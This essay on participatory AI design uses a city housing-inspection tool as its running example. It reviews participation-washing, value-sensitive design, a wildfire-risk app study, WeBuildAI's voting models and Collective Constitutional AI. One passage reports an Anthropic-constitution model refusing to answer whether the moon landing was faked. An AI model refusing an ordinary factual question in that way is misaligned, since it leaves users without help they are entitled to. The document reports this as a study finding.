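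**The people most affected** know things that nobody else involved does, and Young argues that starting with them directs technology towards problems people actually have. However, a team has to guess who they are before the system exists. A panel of tenants without heating would also leave out a family whose mould repair moves down the list because heating takes priority. Law or custom can exclude some people altogether. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that children affected by a public system had no say because the law considered them unable to decide.

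Volunteers are cheap to recruit and usually care about the subject, but they are also people with the time, literacy and contacts to find out about a project. Birhane and colleagues observe that participation typically excludes the worst-off, who lack these advantages.

A mixed panel would cover more of these gaps than any single method. The department could fill half the seats with tenants chosen at random from all tenants, including those who have never complained, and reserve the rest for the tenants' union and people with urgent repairs.

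Some teams use stand-ins for the people affected. Delgado and colleagues found teachers standing in for children, actors for patients, and technology workers for people from backgrounds similar to their own. Other teams trained a model on people's choices and let it vote for them, although in one project participants' priorities changed while they were still answering questions. Stand-ins can catch obvious errors, but they can't agree to anything on behalf of the people they represent.

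### Participation-washing and unpaid work

Participation can also do harm by making a decision look fairer than it was. Birhane and colleagues trace this use of participation to British colonial rule in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and so claimed legitimacy from the people it governed. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out that when cities require a workshop before issuing a building permit, experts may hold one and ignore what people say there.

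Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. By participation as justice, they mean long partnerships that benefit both sides. They point out that AI already depends on an enormous amount of participation as work. People who identify pictures to prove they aren't robots help to label data, and drivers who use Google Maps supply the data on their movements that it uses to predict traffic. Much of this work happens without consent, credit or pay.

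Some of this hardly counts as participation. Birhane and colleagues think people participate only if they know they are participating, which would exclude most of those drivers. But both papers identify the same danger for a project like the housing tool. If tenants spend six evenings correcting the department's records and have no say in how it uses them, then even if the invitation called it participation, they have done unpaid data work.

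### Can participation scale?

Repeating a participatory process costs much more than copying software. If a city pays 30 tenants $25 an hour to attend six three-hour meetings about a software tool, the total is $13,500, which a housing department could probably afford. A vendor that sells the tool to 200 cities and repeats the process in each would pay $2.7 million. Sloane and colleagues see a basic conflict between companies' expectation that a product can enter new markets without a matching rise in costs and the new work that a partnership needs in every place.

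The conflict is sharpest for general-purpose models. Suresh and colleagues argue that such models have a "participatory ceiling". When a model has an unlimited range of uses, nobody can say which communities it will affect or what they should discuss, so affected people can't meaningfully shape it.

Their answer is to involve people closer to where the model is used. They propose a "subfloor" above the general model for a single field, such as clinical care or journalism, where people agree on shared data, tools and rules. Communities then shape each particular application. In housing, tenants' groups from many cities could save a lot of repeated work by writing one set of test cases about heating and mould, and each city's tenants would decide only what counts as urgent locally. The company that built the general model would still control it, and each application would inherit the model's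 biases.

### The lack of a mandate

The 30 tenants are unelected, so letting them overrule the housing director, who answers to an elected council, may weaken democratic control of the city. Birhane and colleagues favour participation but accept much of this objection. They argue that participation can't replace democratic politics, especially where the state uses force to apply the law, and that private companies shouldn't present their own panels as a substitute.

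In Maas and Moreno Inglés's account, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich goes further, arguing that participation needs a strong justification, such as coercive power over people's lives, because it is expensive and slow and may produce worse decisions. He holds that AI adds no new coercion, since it is coercive only in sectors, such as the courts, that already were. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI in medicine, finance or justice, and that this is also a form of coercion.

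Their reply stretches the idea of coercion a long way, but the case for resident control over the inspection tool doesn't depend on it. Housing enforcement is coercive with or without software, so even on Himmelreich's terms residents have a claim to democratic control over it. Whether the city council already provides that control is still in dispute, since an elected council can overlook a minority for a long time. Arnstein quotes a critic who doubted that residents had such control in Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York neighbourhood of 450,000 people that received no urban renewal money in the programme's first 15 years.

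Philadelphia's arrangement answers most of the objection. Residents could delay a plan until the city had negotiated with them, but the elected council kept the final decision. The objection is also weaker when a panel advises a company, because the company's product managers have no public mandate either.

### Terms that would make participation count

Critics of participation-washing mostly want better terms for participants. Sloane and colleagues ask for consent, a way to opt out, and pay. Philadelphia paid its citizen leaders $7 a meeting, but most Model Cities residents didn't know they could claim back the cost of babysitting and transport. Pay is often still low. Dai notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states. Payment also carries a risk, since some mayors privately boasted to Arnstein's contemporaries of hiring militant leaders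 to silence them. Paying an independent residents' group, which then pays its members, makes it harder to silence people this way.

If the terms of influence were published, people would know what they are agreeing to before they commit their time. For the housing tool, tenants might decide what counts as urgent and advise on the choice of vendor, but have no say over the budget. Mushkani proposes that every record of a participatory project state the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. A team that can't say which decisions people influenced, and how, has probably only consulted them.

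The department could also promise to answer each recommendation in writing, with reasons for any refusal. It could still refuse, but there would be a record of its decision. A dated reply to Stephen Geskey's advice against Michigan's automated fraud rules would have shown when the agency received the advice and who rejected it.

The strongest power participants can have is a right to refuse. Birhane and colleagues count refusal as a form of participation and give the example of Māori speakers who withheld recordings of their language from companies. Maas and Moreno Inglés want affected people to be able to stop a system before anyone develops it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) suggests "pause triggers", along with rights to audit and contest a system. A pause may suit the housing tool better than a veto, because a panel that rejects the tool also decides for families whose broken heating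 the tool might have found. During a pause, the council could hear both sides and decide.

### What leads public bodies to involve people

Arnstein thought officials rarely give up power unless someone makes them. About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of them this followed angry demands from citizens.

For Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), Judith Townend interviewed eight civil servants and participation specialists who had worked in or with UK government departments. She began the interviews with a fictional scenario for them to complete, so that they could speak more freely. Most described a risk-averse culture in which colleagues feared the consequences of opening their work to the public and the media. They thought public involvement needed senior supporters, enough time and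 its own budget. They also saw the government's push for AI as an opportunity, because well-designed public involvement in AI projects could make the practice more acceptable across the civil service.

Eight interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. The interviewees had all taken part in central government exercises that went ahead, so they were better placed to describe obstacles inside a department than to judge what outside pressure might achieve.

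## How are a community's values turned into design requirements?

Suppose several tenants on the housing department's panel say that nobody should go cold because an office is slow. Before a programmer can build anything from that, someone has to decide what counts as cold, how slow is too slow and what the software must do about it. Any of those decisions can depart from what the tenants meant. Value-sensitive design is an orderly way to make them.

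### Three kinds of investigation

Friedman and colleagues divide the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In the empirical investigation, it studies people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments, and checks whether what they do matches what they say. In the technical investigation, it examines which values an existing design helps or hinders, and how a new design could support those values better. The team goes back and forth between the three.

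One of their examples is a project on cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. The researchers first defined informed consent as requiring that a user receive accurate information about likely harms and benefits, understand it, be competent to decide, be free from pressure, and have a clear chance to refuse. They then checked how two leading browsers had changed between 1995 and 1999. The controls had improved, but both browsers still accepted every cookie unless the user changed the settings, and neither explained what harm or benefit a cookie might bring.

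The researchers next built a version of the Mozilla browser with a sidebar that listed each cookie as it arrived. Early evaluations led them to add another condition, minimal distraction, to their definition of consent, because people who face constant requests start to accept or refuse without thinking. They learned this by building a tool, which is a good reason to keep definitions open to revision after programming starts.

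Empirical work can also involve people the team had overlooked. In another project, researchers gave office workers a large screen showing a live view of a public plaza, to see whether it had the benefits of a window. They realised that the screen also affected the people crossing the plaza, so they surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy. The researchers would have missed this concern if they had studied only the office workers.

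### From a value to a number

Turning a value such as "nobody should go cold" into code takes several steps. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) arranges them in a three-level "value hierarchy". The value is at the top. The norms below it state what respecting the value means in a particular setting, and each norm has requirements below it that designers can work to.

The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports an example about housing for hens from one of Van de Poel's lectures. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements are at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

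An inspector can check those figures with a tape measure. But 450 square centimetres is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and many people would say that a hen with so little room is not doing well. Someone in the audience asked whether designers who care about animal welfare should design battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said the method doesn't cover it.

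A team can also work up the hierarchy by asking what each requirement is for. If the inspection tool adds ten points for every past violation, the purpose might be to find landlords who repeatedly break the housing code, and the purpose of finding them might be to keep tenants safe. A requirement that nobody can connect to a value is probably there out of habit or because the data was easy to get.

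The team has to decide what the value means before writing any norms. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy that would lead to different versions of a health app. The last column applies them to the inspection tool.

| Privacy as | The health app should | The inspection tool should |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while | Delete the complainant's name once the repair is done |
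| Control | Let users decide who sees what, and change their minds later | Ask each tenant whether the landlord may see the complaint |
| Contextual integrity (information flows only where the norms of its setting allow) | Build in agreed rules, such as sharing with doctors but not employers | Never pass complaints to debt collectors, whatever a tenant has agreed to |

A panel could vote unanimously for "privacy" without noticing that its members had different rows in mind.

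### Ways of asking

Van de Poel lists 17 methods associated with value-sensitive design, many of them borrowed from social science. The most familiar is the interview, which gives a tenant time to explain, for instance, that they fear their landlord more than the mould. But people don't always act as they say they do, and separate interviews don't show how tenants would respond to one another, which matters for questions like what makes a queue fair.

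Scenarios are short stories about a system in use, perhaps years after its launch or from the viewpoint of someone it harms. They help people think about effects they have never experienced, but the writer chooses which harms to include. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, a 2022 empirical study, found that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology. A writer who considers only good and bad consequences could therefore leave out a broken promise that hurt nobody.

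Wireframes, simple drawings of a product's screens, are good for finding what will confuse people, but they focus attention on the screens and away from anything that appears only in use. Van de Poel cites Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera and display. People felt it invaded their privacy even when it wasn't recording, and a drawing of its display would probably not have revealed that.

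In a co-design workshop, participants develop ideas with the designers, so they can change a proposal as well as comment on it. Workshops take more of people's time, and confident speakers can dominate them. Van de Poel warns that negotiated designs may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised people and future generations.

### A wildfire app before it existed

In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) combined several of these methods in Los Angeles County, where fires destroyed more than 16,000 structures in January 2025. They were planning a phone app that would assess a property's wildfire risk. A resident would photograph the outside of their home, and the app would combine the picture with satellite, weather and vegetation data to produce a score and advice. When the study began, the researchers had drawings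 of eight screens but no model. One screen showed an invented score of 72 out of 100, plus or minus 10 points, labelled "high risk".

Seven residents joined a 90-minute online town hall in December 2025 and filled in a survey in stages between the presentations and discussions. Another 23 watched a recording and took the same survey by mid-March 2026. Two-thirds of the 30 respondents said they would be likely or very likely to use the app.

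Residents raised different issues depending on what the researchers showed them. When asked what was unclear or missing in the screens, they mostly wrote about the screens themselves, such as what 72 out of 100 meant, how to take the photograph and which part of it had raised the score. After seeing four cards with different houses and yards, the town hall participants discussed things the researchers had left out, including wind, eucalyptus trees, vacant lots and neighbours who don't maintain their land.

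The residents were involved early enough to influence the data and the model, but the researchers had already decided to build an app. None of the four discussion questions covered whether to build one. A resident who would have preferred help paying to clear brush had no obvious place to say so, although cost turned out to be the most common barrier to acting on the app's advice (19 of 29 people chose it).

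The researchers turned the answers into requirements in five steps:

1. They looked for related patterns in the survey answers, written comments and discussions.
2. They grouped related patterns into a "value dimension", such as privacy boundaries.
3. They summarised the evidence for each dimension as a short finding, and kept residents' own words where the numbers missed something.
4. They wrote one or more requirements in response to each finding.
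5. They paired each requirement with what might happen if the app didn't meet it.

The result is a table called the AI Value Map, with nine rows, one for each dimension.

### From a worry about insurers to a requirement

The row on privacy starts from a survey question about concerns, which 28 people answered. Eighteen of them (64%) chose privacy or data security, the most common choice, and 11 worried about how the app would use their photographs. One person wrote that the app might sell their information to insurance companies.

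Hosseini and colleagues interpreted this as a need for clear limits on data and wrote three requirements. Before a resident uploads anything, the app must explain how it will use, store and delete the photographs and results, and who will have access to them. Residents must be able to view and permanently delete the data it stores. The app must not share anything with a third party unless the resident has separately and explicitly agreed. The last column lists the likely consequences of ignoring this need. Residents may refuse to upload photographs, and any unexpected sharing would confirm their fears.

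Insurers also appear in the row on trust because some residents hoped the app would help them deal with insurers. One resident wanted to keep their house in a condition that would stop an insurer from refusing to renew the policy. The researchers responded by keeping the app disconnected from insurers by default but letting residents export their own records.

In Van de Poel's terms, the researchers treated privacy as control. This protects residents less if an insurer offers a discount to customers who send in a good score, because keeping a score private then starts to look like an admission that it is bad. Treating privacy as contextual integrity could lead to a stricter requirement that insurers never receive the scores, but then the resident worried about renewal couldn't use their score. The eighteen ticks next to "privacy or data security" show that the app needs some protection but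 not which version residents would prefer, so the researchers had to supply most of the detail.

The sample limits the findings further. Hosseini and colleagues recruited whoever they could reach through community networks, social media and flyers. Three respondents lived in Pasadena and none in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, although the worst damage was in and around those three places. About five in six had never had to evacuate or suffered property damage in a wildfire. The researchers call the requirements provisional and plan to work with people in the burned areas next.

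Nobody has tested the requirements in a working system either. More than three-quarters of respondents rated the app as somewhat or very fair across neighbourhoods, but it had never scored a house. Some of the requirements are still closer to norms. "Explain in plain language", for example, can be checked only once someone adds a test, such as whether nine out of ten residents can say who will see their photographs. Finishing the app would not solve the harder problem of validating whether its design embodies the values its makers intended. Van de Poel notes that no good methods yet exist for this.

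### When values conflict

The wildfire residents thought a fair score should take account of the land next door. They also wanted control over information about their own property. These wishes conflict, because the app would have to assess the land of neighbours who never installed it or agreed to the assessment. Hosseini and colleagues don't include this conflict among the design tensions they discuss.

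Van de Poel distinguishes conflicts between values from conflicts between people. People may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means or what it requires in a particular case. Drawing up each side's value hierarchy can show where they disagree. For example, two tenants who seem to have opposite views of fairness may disagree only about whether a cold home can wait two days or five.

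Values can conflict. Suppose the housing department could use smart-meter readings to find unheated homes, but tenants don't want officials to know when they are at home. Within two days, the tool finds 50% of unheated homes with no readings, 65% with readings only from tenants who agree, and 90% with readings from everyone.

One approach is to make a **trade-off**, putting both values on a common scale and choosing the design with the best total, as cost-benefit analysis does. But someone has to decide how many cold homes justify looking into one household's daily routine, and some tenants will refuse to make that comparison.

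The department could instead set a **threshold** for each value. If it requires the tool to find at least 60% of unheated homes and to use no readings without consent, only the third design passes. Thresholds can be crude, because a design that finds 59% fails however well it protects privacy. If the panel raises the minimum to 80%, none of the three designs passes.

That would be a reason to try a **redesign**. When one boiler fails, the department could text every home in the block to ask who else has no heating, which might find most of the cold homes without any meter data. Redesign can also work on a large scale. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* describes a well-known Dutch case in which engineers first planned to dam the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet, to protect the land from floods. Fishermen and environmental groups objected that this would destroy its saltwater ecosystem.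 The engineers then designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather, which protected the land and kept the water salty.

A team can also reconsider what a value requires. If tenants mainly object to officials knowing when they are at home, a daily total might be acceptable where half-hourly readings are not. Van de Poel calls this respecification. It can resolve the objection, or it can just redefine the value so that the objection no longer counts, so the tenants who objected should judge whether the change meets their concern.

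If every design fails and nobody can think of a better one, the department has to lower a threshold or build nothing. The value hierarchy doesn't cover whether to build, so someone has to list building nothing as an option at the start, along with its benefits and drawbacks. In this case, the department might spend the money on four more inspectors instead.

When people disagree about what they want, designers can use "value dams and flows", a technique from value-sensitive design. They include the features that most people want (flows) and avoid those that some people strongly oppose (dams). In the wildfire app, an automatic link to insurers would probably be a dam. The technique doesn't specify how many people must object for a feature to count as a dam, which is partly a question of how to combine people's judgments. People can also agree on a requirement for different reasons. A landlord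 and a tenant may both want two days' notice of an inspection, the landlord to find the keys and the tenant to arrange time off work.

### How designers handle values

Two studies from 2026 suggest that professional designers find it hard to turn values into design requirements. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 designers to invent an AI tool for their own profession in 20 minutes. Each designer picked one value from a list of ten, most often efficiency, and used AI programs such as ChatGPT for ideas. Sixteen struggled to turn their value into anything concrete, and 13 tended to accept the AI's suggestions too early, partly because the suggestions sounded expert and seemed to fit the value. One designer who had chosen autonomy sketched a tool that automatically checks designs against an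 organisation's standards, with no visible way to overrule it.

The designers were better at noticing that something was wrong than at describing what would be right. If the same is true of tenants, asking them "What should this tool never do?" may get more useful answers than asking "What do you value?" That is a guess, because the study included only designers, each working alone with a single value. The study also had no comparison group working without AI.

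The AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit is meant to make designers slow down and think about harms while an idea is still easy to change. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. The first is a library that explains eight things AI can do, such as forecasting or detecting. The second is a set of 24 cards, each of which defines a value and lists questions about how a design might support or harm it. The third is a grid on which designers put one value along each axis and place their ideas in between.

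The researchers first showed 30 designers videos of an early version without the grid. On a seven-point scale, the designers gave it 6.47 for usefulness but only 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Twenty-six were reluctant to leave their usual software to use it, and 21 questioned the sliders for scoring each value. One asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. The researchers removed the sliders, added the grid and moved everything into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use.

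Twelve designers then tried the new version on a design task of about 45 minutes. One had sketched an app that automatically suggested breaks to stressed students. With the autonomy card next to another card, the designer saw that the app took the decision away from the student. The designer then restructured the whole idea. Eleven of the 12 came up with specific features only after using the cards.

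Designers who saw the cards about harm in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 major changes to their concept, compared with 1.84 for those who saw them later. This fits the argument for raising harms early, but it is weak evidence. The designers moved through the toolkit as they liked, so the more reflective ones may have picked up those cards sooner. The averages are also puzzling, because whole numbers of changes among 12 or fewer people can't produce either figure. The researchers counted changes to the concepts but didn't test whether the resulting products would treat anyone better.

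### Who decides which values count?

In all these projects, professionals turned the community's values into design requirements. In the wildfire study, for example, one researcher sorted the residents' comments into themes, and the research team wrote the requirements. Critics can fairly object that this lets designers choose which values count and present the choice as the community's. Designers who favour efficiency when free to choose may also read that preference into what residents tell them.

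Van de Poel's approach requires some filtering of a community's values. People may think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, and a designer shouldn't build that in just because a resident asked for it. Van de Poel doesn't want designers or their clients to decide alone which values to include, but suggests that people examine them together. That is a good principle, but someone still has to write up the discussion, usually a member of the project team.

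Designers can at least be open about which values are their own. Friedman and colleagues describe how the team behind UrbanSim, a program that simulates how cities grow, committed itself to fairness, accountability and democracy. The team distinguished these from values that only some users held, such as walkable neighbourhoods or room for business to expand, and let users choose the measures that mattered to them. It also had to change the program to support some of those users' values. To model walking, for example, the program had to divide the city into smaller areas than it needed for car traffic.

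The main reply to the objection is traceability, which means keeping a record that links each requirement to the evidence behind it. The Delft Design for Values Institute argues that when designers are explicit about their choices, stakeholders can hold them to account. Hosseini and colleagues say their map lets people check whether residents' input changed the system or was only written down.

Their map shows how this could work. Residents worried that the app would overlook wind. The corresponding requirements are to provide current local risk information and to make clear which changing conditions the photo-based assessment leaves out. These requirements may be sensible engineering, but they aren't quite what the residents were asking for. Because the map shows the finding next to the requirements, residents can see the difference and object.

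Traceability doesn't help with comments that never became findings, or with questions nobody asked. If the housing department already answers the panel's recommendations in writing, it could also answer comments that led to no requirement, and let the panel correct the requirements before any programmer sees them.

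## How are many people's judgments combined in one system?

People who agree on a list of requirements can still disagree about which case should come first. Two tenants may both want heating and mould problems to count as urgent but rank the same two homes in opposite order. A system that has to choose between the homes needs a rule for combining their judgments, and different rules can favour different people.

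### A food charity whose models vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes calls from shops and canteens with food about to expire. A dispatcher picks an organisation to receive the food, such as a shelter or a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to suggest recipients, but its staff weren't sure how much further volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need.

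*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent designing that software with the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each participant built a model of their own judgment, a small program meant to rank recipients as they would. Each model's ranking then counted as a vote on each donation.

The researchers took eight factors from earlier interviews about fair allocation, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. They chose the factors that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. Each participant then saw two made-up recipients on a web page and chose which should get the food. One might be 10 minutes away in an area with 10% poverty, and the other 35 minutes away in an area with 40% poverty. Each participant made 40 to 50 of these choices.

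The software estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor by finding the weights that best fit their answers. A recipient's score is the weighted sum β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … , where each x is a factor, such as travel time, and each β is the weight the person answering gave it. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, the model adds random noise to each score. It therefore gives the higher-scoring recipient a high probability of being chosen when two scores are far apart, and a probability near 50% when they are close.

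Participants could also write a rule by hand, giving points to each factor. Fifteen people compared their learned model with their handwritten rule, looked at the cases where the two disagreed, and chose one. Ten chose the learned model and five chose the rule. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models matched an average of 83% of their answers to 50 new questions, and the handwritten rules matched 78%.

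When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings by Borda count. With m recipients, the one in place k gets m − k points, so with three recipients, first place earns 2 points, second 1 and third 0. The dispatcher sees the twelve recipients with the most points, along with how each group ranked them, and makes the final decision.

### Changing the weights and the options

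Suppose a bakery offers a carload of bread. It could go to a nearby shelter, a pantry in the poorest district or an after-school club, and three groups rank these options as follows.

| Group | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Shelter | Pantry | Club |
| Recipient organisations | Pantry | Club | Shelter |
| Volunteers | Shelter | Club | Pantry |

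If staff have 50 votes, recipient organisations 30 and volunteers 20, the shelter scores (50 × 2) + (30 × 0) + (20 × 2) = 140. The pantry scores (50 × 1) + (30 × 2) + (20 × 0) = 110, and the club scores 50. The next table shows what happens when the votes change, and then when the club closes early and drops off the list.

| Votes for staff, recipients and volunteers | Options | Shelter | Pantry | Club | Winner |
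|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | All three | 140 | 110 | 50 | Shelter |
| 30, 45, 25 | All three | 110 | 120 | 70 | Pantry |
| 30, 45, 25 | Club closed | 55 | 45 | – | Shelter |

Although nobody changes their mind, the new weights move the bread to the pantry, and the club's closure moves it back to the shelter. The club had come last in both earlier counts. Whoever sets the weights or draws up the list of options can therefore decide the result without casting a vote.

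At 412 Food Rescue, the participants set the weights. All but one thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The software divided each group's votes equally among its members' models. With three staff models and eight from recipient organisations, each staff model had about 15% of the votes and each recipient model had 3%.

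Participants gave staff the most votes because staff run the operation and know it best. That is a fair reason, but the people who eat the food had no vote on the weights. Employees of the recipient organisations represented them because, Lee and colleagues explain, the charity had no contact details for the people eating the food, who generally knew nothing about how it arrived. The researchers had also chosen the eight factors. Even a practical filter, such as requiring a recipient to stay open for at least two more hours, can change the winner, as the club's closure did.

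Lee and colleagues think it is virtually impossible for participants to gain by voting dishonestly, because each participant's model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. That seems too confident, because a pantry manager knows the pantry's size and the local poverty rate, and could favour organisations of similar size and with similar poverty rates in every answer.

### Testing the votes on past donations

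The researchers ran the system on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers. They measured inequality with the Gini index, on which 0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the system. The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations got about 20% of the total, up from about 5%. The median poverty rate in the areas that received food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

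This is a clear improvement on the dispatchers, but the comparison doesn't show that participation caused it. Choosing recipients at random was more equal still, with a Gini index of 32, though it did less to favour poorer areas. One analyst's formula using the same eight factors might have done as well as the 23 voting models, but the researchers didn't test one. The comparison was also a simulation, so it didn't allow for volunteers declining trips or pantries refusing donations. When the paper came out, the system was not yet in use, though the researchers planned to deploy it.

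Interviews showed that staff had assumed volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave equal weight to recipients' needs. By taking part, staff also found that they had been following different policies, with some favouring mid-sized organisations and others large ones. All the participants said involving several groups made them trust the algorithm and the charity more. But one volunteer came to trust the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

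### Letting the public write a chatbot's rules

412 Food Rescue could email the people on its contact list, but a company that makes a general-purpose model has no list of everyone the model affects. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used a sample of the public for the 2023 vote, mentioned earlier, on a model's principles. They built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model produces pairs of answers, an AI system judges which answer in each pair fits a principle better, and training makes the model favour answers like that one.

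Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the 1,002 American participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. Today's AI agents can send emails, so it might be relevant now.

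The researchers chose among the 275 statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other group that agrees. Suppose the groups contain 65% and 35% of participants. A statement with 98% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller has 88% support overall but scores only 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69. A second statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution, even though it has less support overall.

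*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares gives a minority more influence than majority rule would, but only if its members vote alike often enough to form one of the groups. If wheelchair users made up 3% of each of two groups and all rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94.

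The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas. They matched the number in Anthropic's own constitution to make training more likely to work, so the cut-off was not based on how much agreement a rule should have. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

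Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They estimate that about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained at length why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

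The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. In their comparisons of harm, the standard model scored 22 Elo points higher, equivalent to winning about 53% of direct comparisons. The paper's text labels this score "harmlessness" but its table labels it "harmfulness", so it isn't clear which model the raters thought safer.

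The public's model was also slightly worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. People may well want a chatbot that doesn't reflect their political opinions, so this isn't necessarily a failure.

None of these tests measured how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated this for specific principles in any model trained this way. Participants also could not discuss the statements with one another or say which principle should take priority when two conflict, so that was left to the model.

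### Did public input change the companies' models?

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the model's constitution. The constitution's next major rewrite came from a different process. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and credits Anthropic staff and external reviewers, but its credits don't mention a public vote. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that this constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of the businesses that deploy Claude, and those businesses' instructions above those of users.

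OpenAI came closer to changing its rules in response to the public. *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where opinions differ, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

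People agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is only a rough measure of support for the rules, because it depends on how the AI interpreted them. OpenAI acknowledges that the AI's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation.

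Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI adopted a change on political content for broad audiences but not proposals on tailored political content or erotica. Caution is reasonable, because a participant judging one political message at a time can't see what happens when someone sends a million of them, each adjusted to its reader. Still, the process was consultation, because OpenAI could reject anything the participants wanted and didn't ask them whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

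A third exercise gave people more time to think. In November 2025, Stanford University and six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, asked 503 people in the United States and India how AI agents should behave. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how participants read balanced briefing material, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but were more open to this if the agent had to get a person's approval before finalising an action. They also wanted agents to ask about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

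These answers are usable because a company could easily require that final approval. But neither Stanford's account nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, names a product or rule that changed as a result. Stanford planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

### Putting participation in layers

Each layer that Suresh and colleagues propose may need a different way to combine people's judgments. In the table, the foundation is the general-purpose model, the subfloor is the resources that housing tools share, and the surface is the city's own inspection tool. The last column goes beyond their proposal.

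| Layer | A question for participants | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Should a summary ever leave out a threat? | A broad public vote that keeps only rules with very wide support |
| Subfloor | Which test complaints about heating and mould should every housing tool get right? | Tenants' groups from many cities discuss each case |
| Surface | Does mould come before wiring in this city? | A local board votes, with weights it has published |

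The main advantage is that people at the surface can answer precise questions about a place they know. At the foundation, even a popular principle can be too vague for anyone to predict its local effects. For example, the public constitution asked for balance, and a model trained to present both sides might summarise "my landlord said he'd change the locks" as a disagreement about access. Tenants could catch this error with a test case in the subfloor, but if they can't fix it there, they need a way to make the company that built the model respond.

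### What people's rankings leave out

People's answers partly depend on the question, yet all these methods rely on those answers to reveal what people think. One member of staff at 412 Food Rescue favoured poorer areas when writing a rule, but focused on travel time when comparing pairs of recipients, because the pairs brought to mind the day's deliveries. A team using only one of the methods would have missed one of these views. Lee and colleagues showed people both models and let them choose, which is a good safeguard but takes several hours per person.

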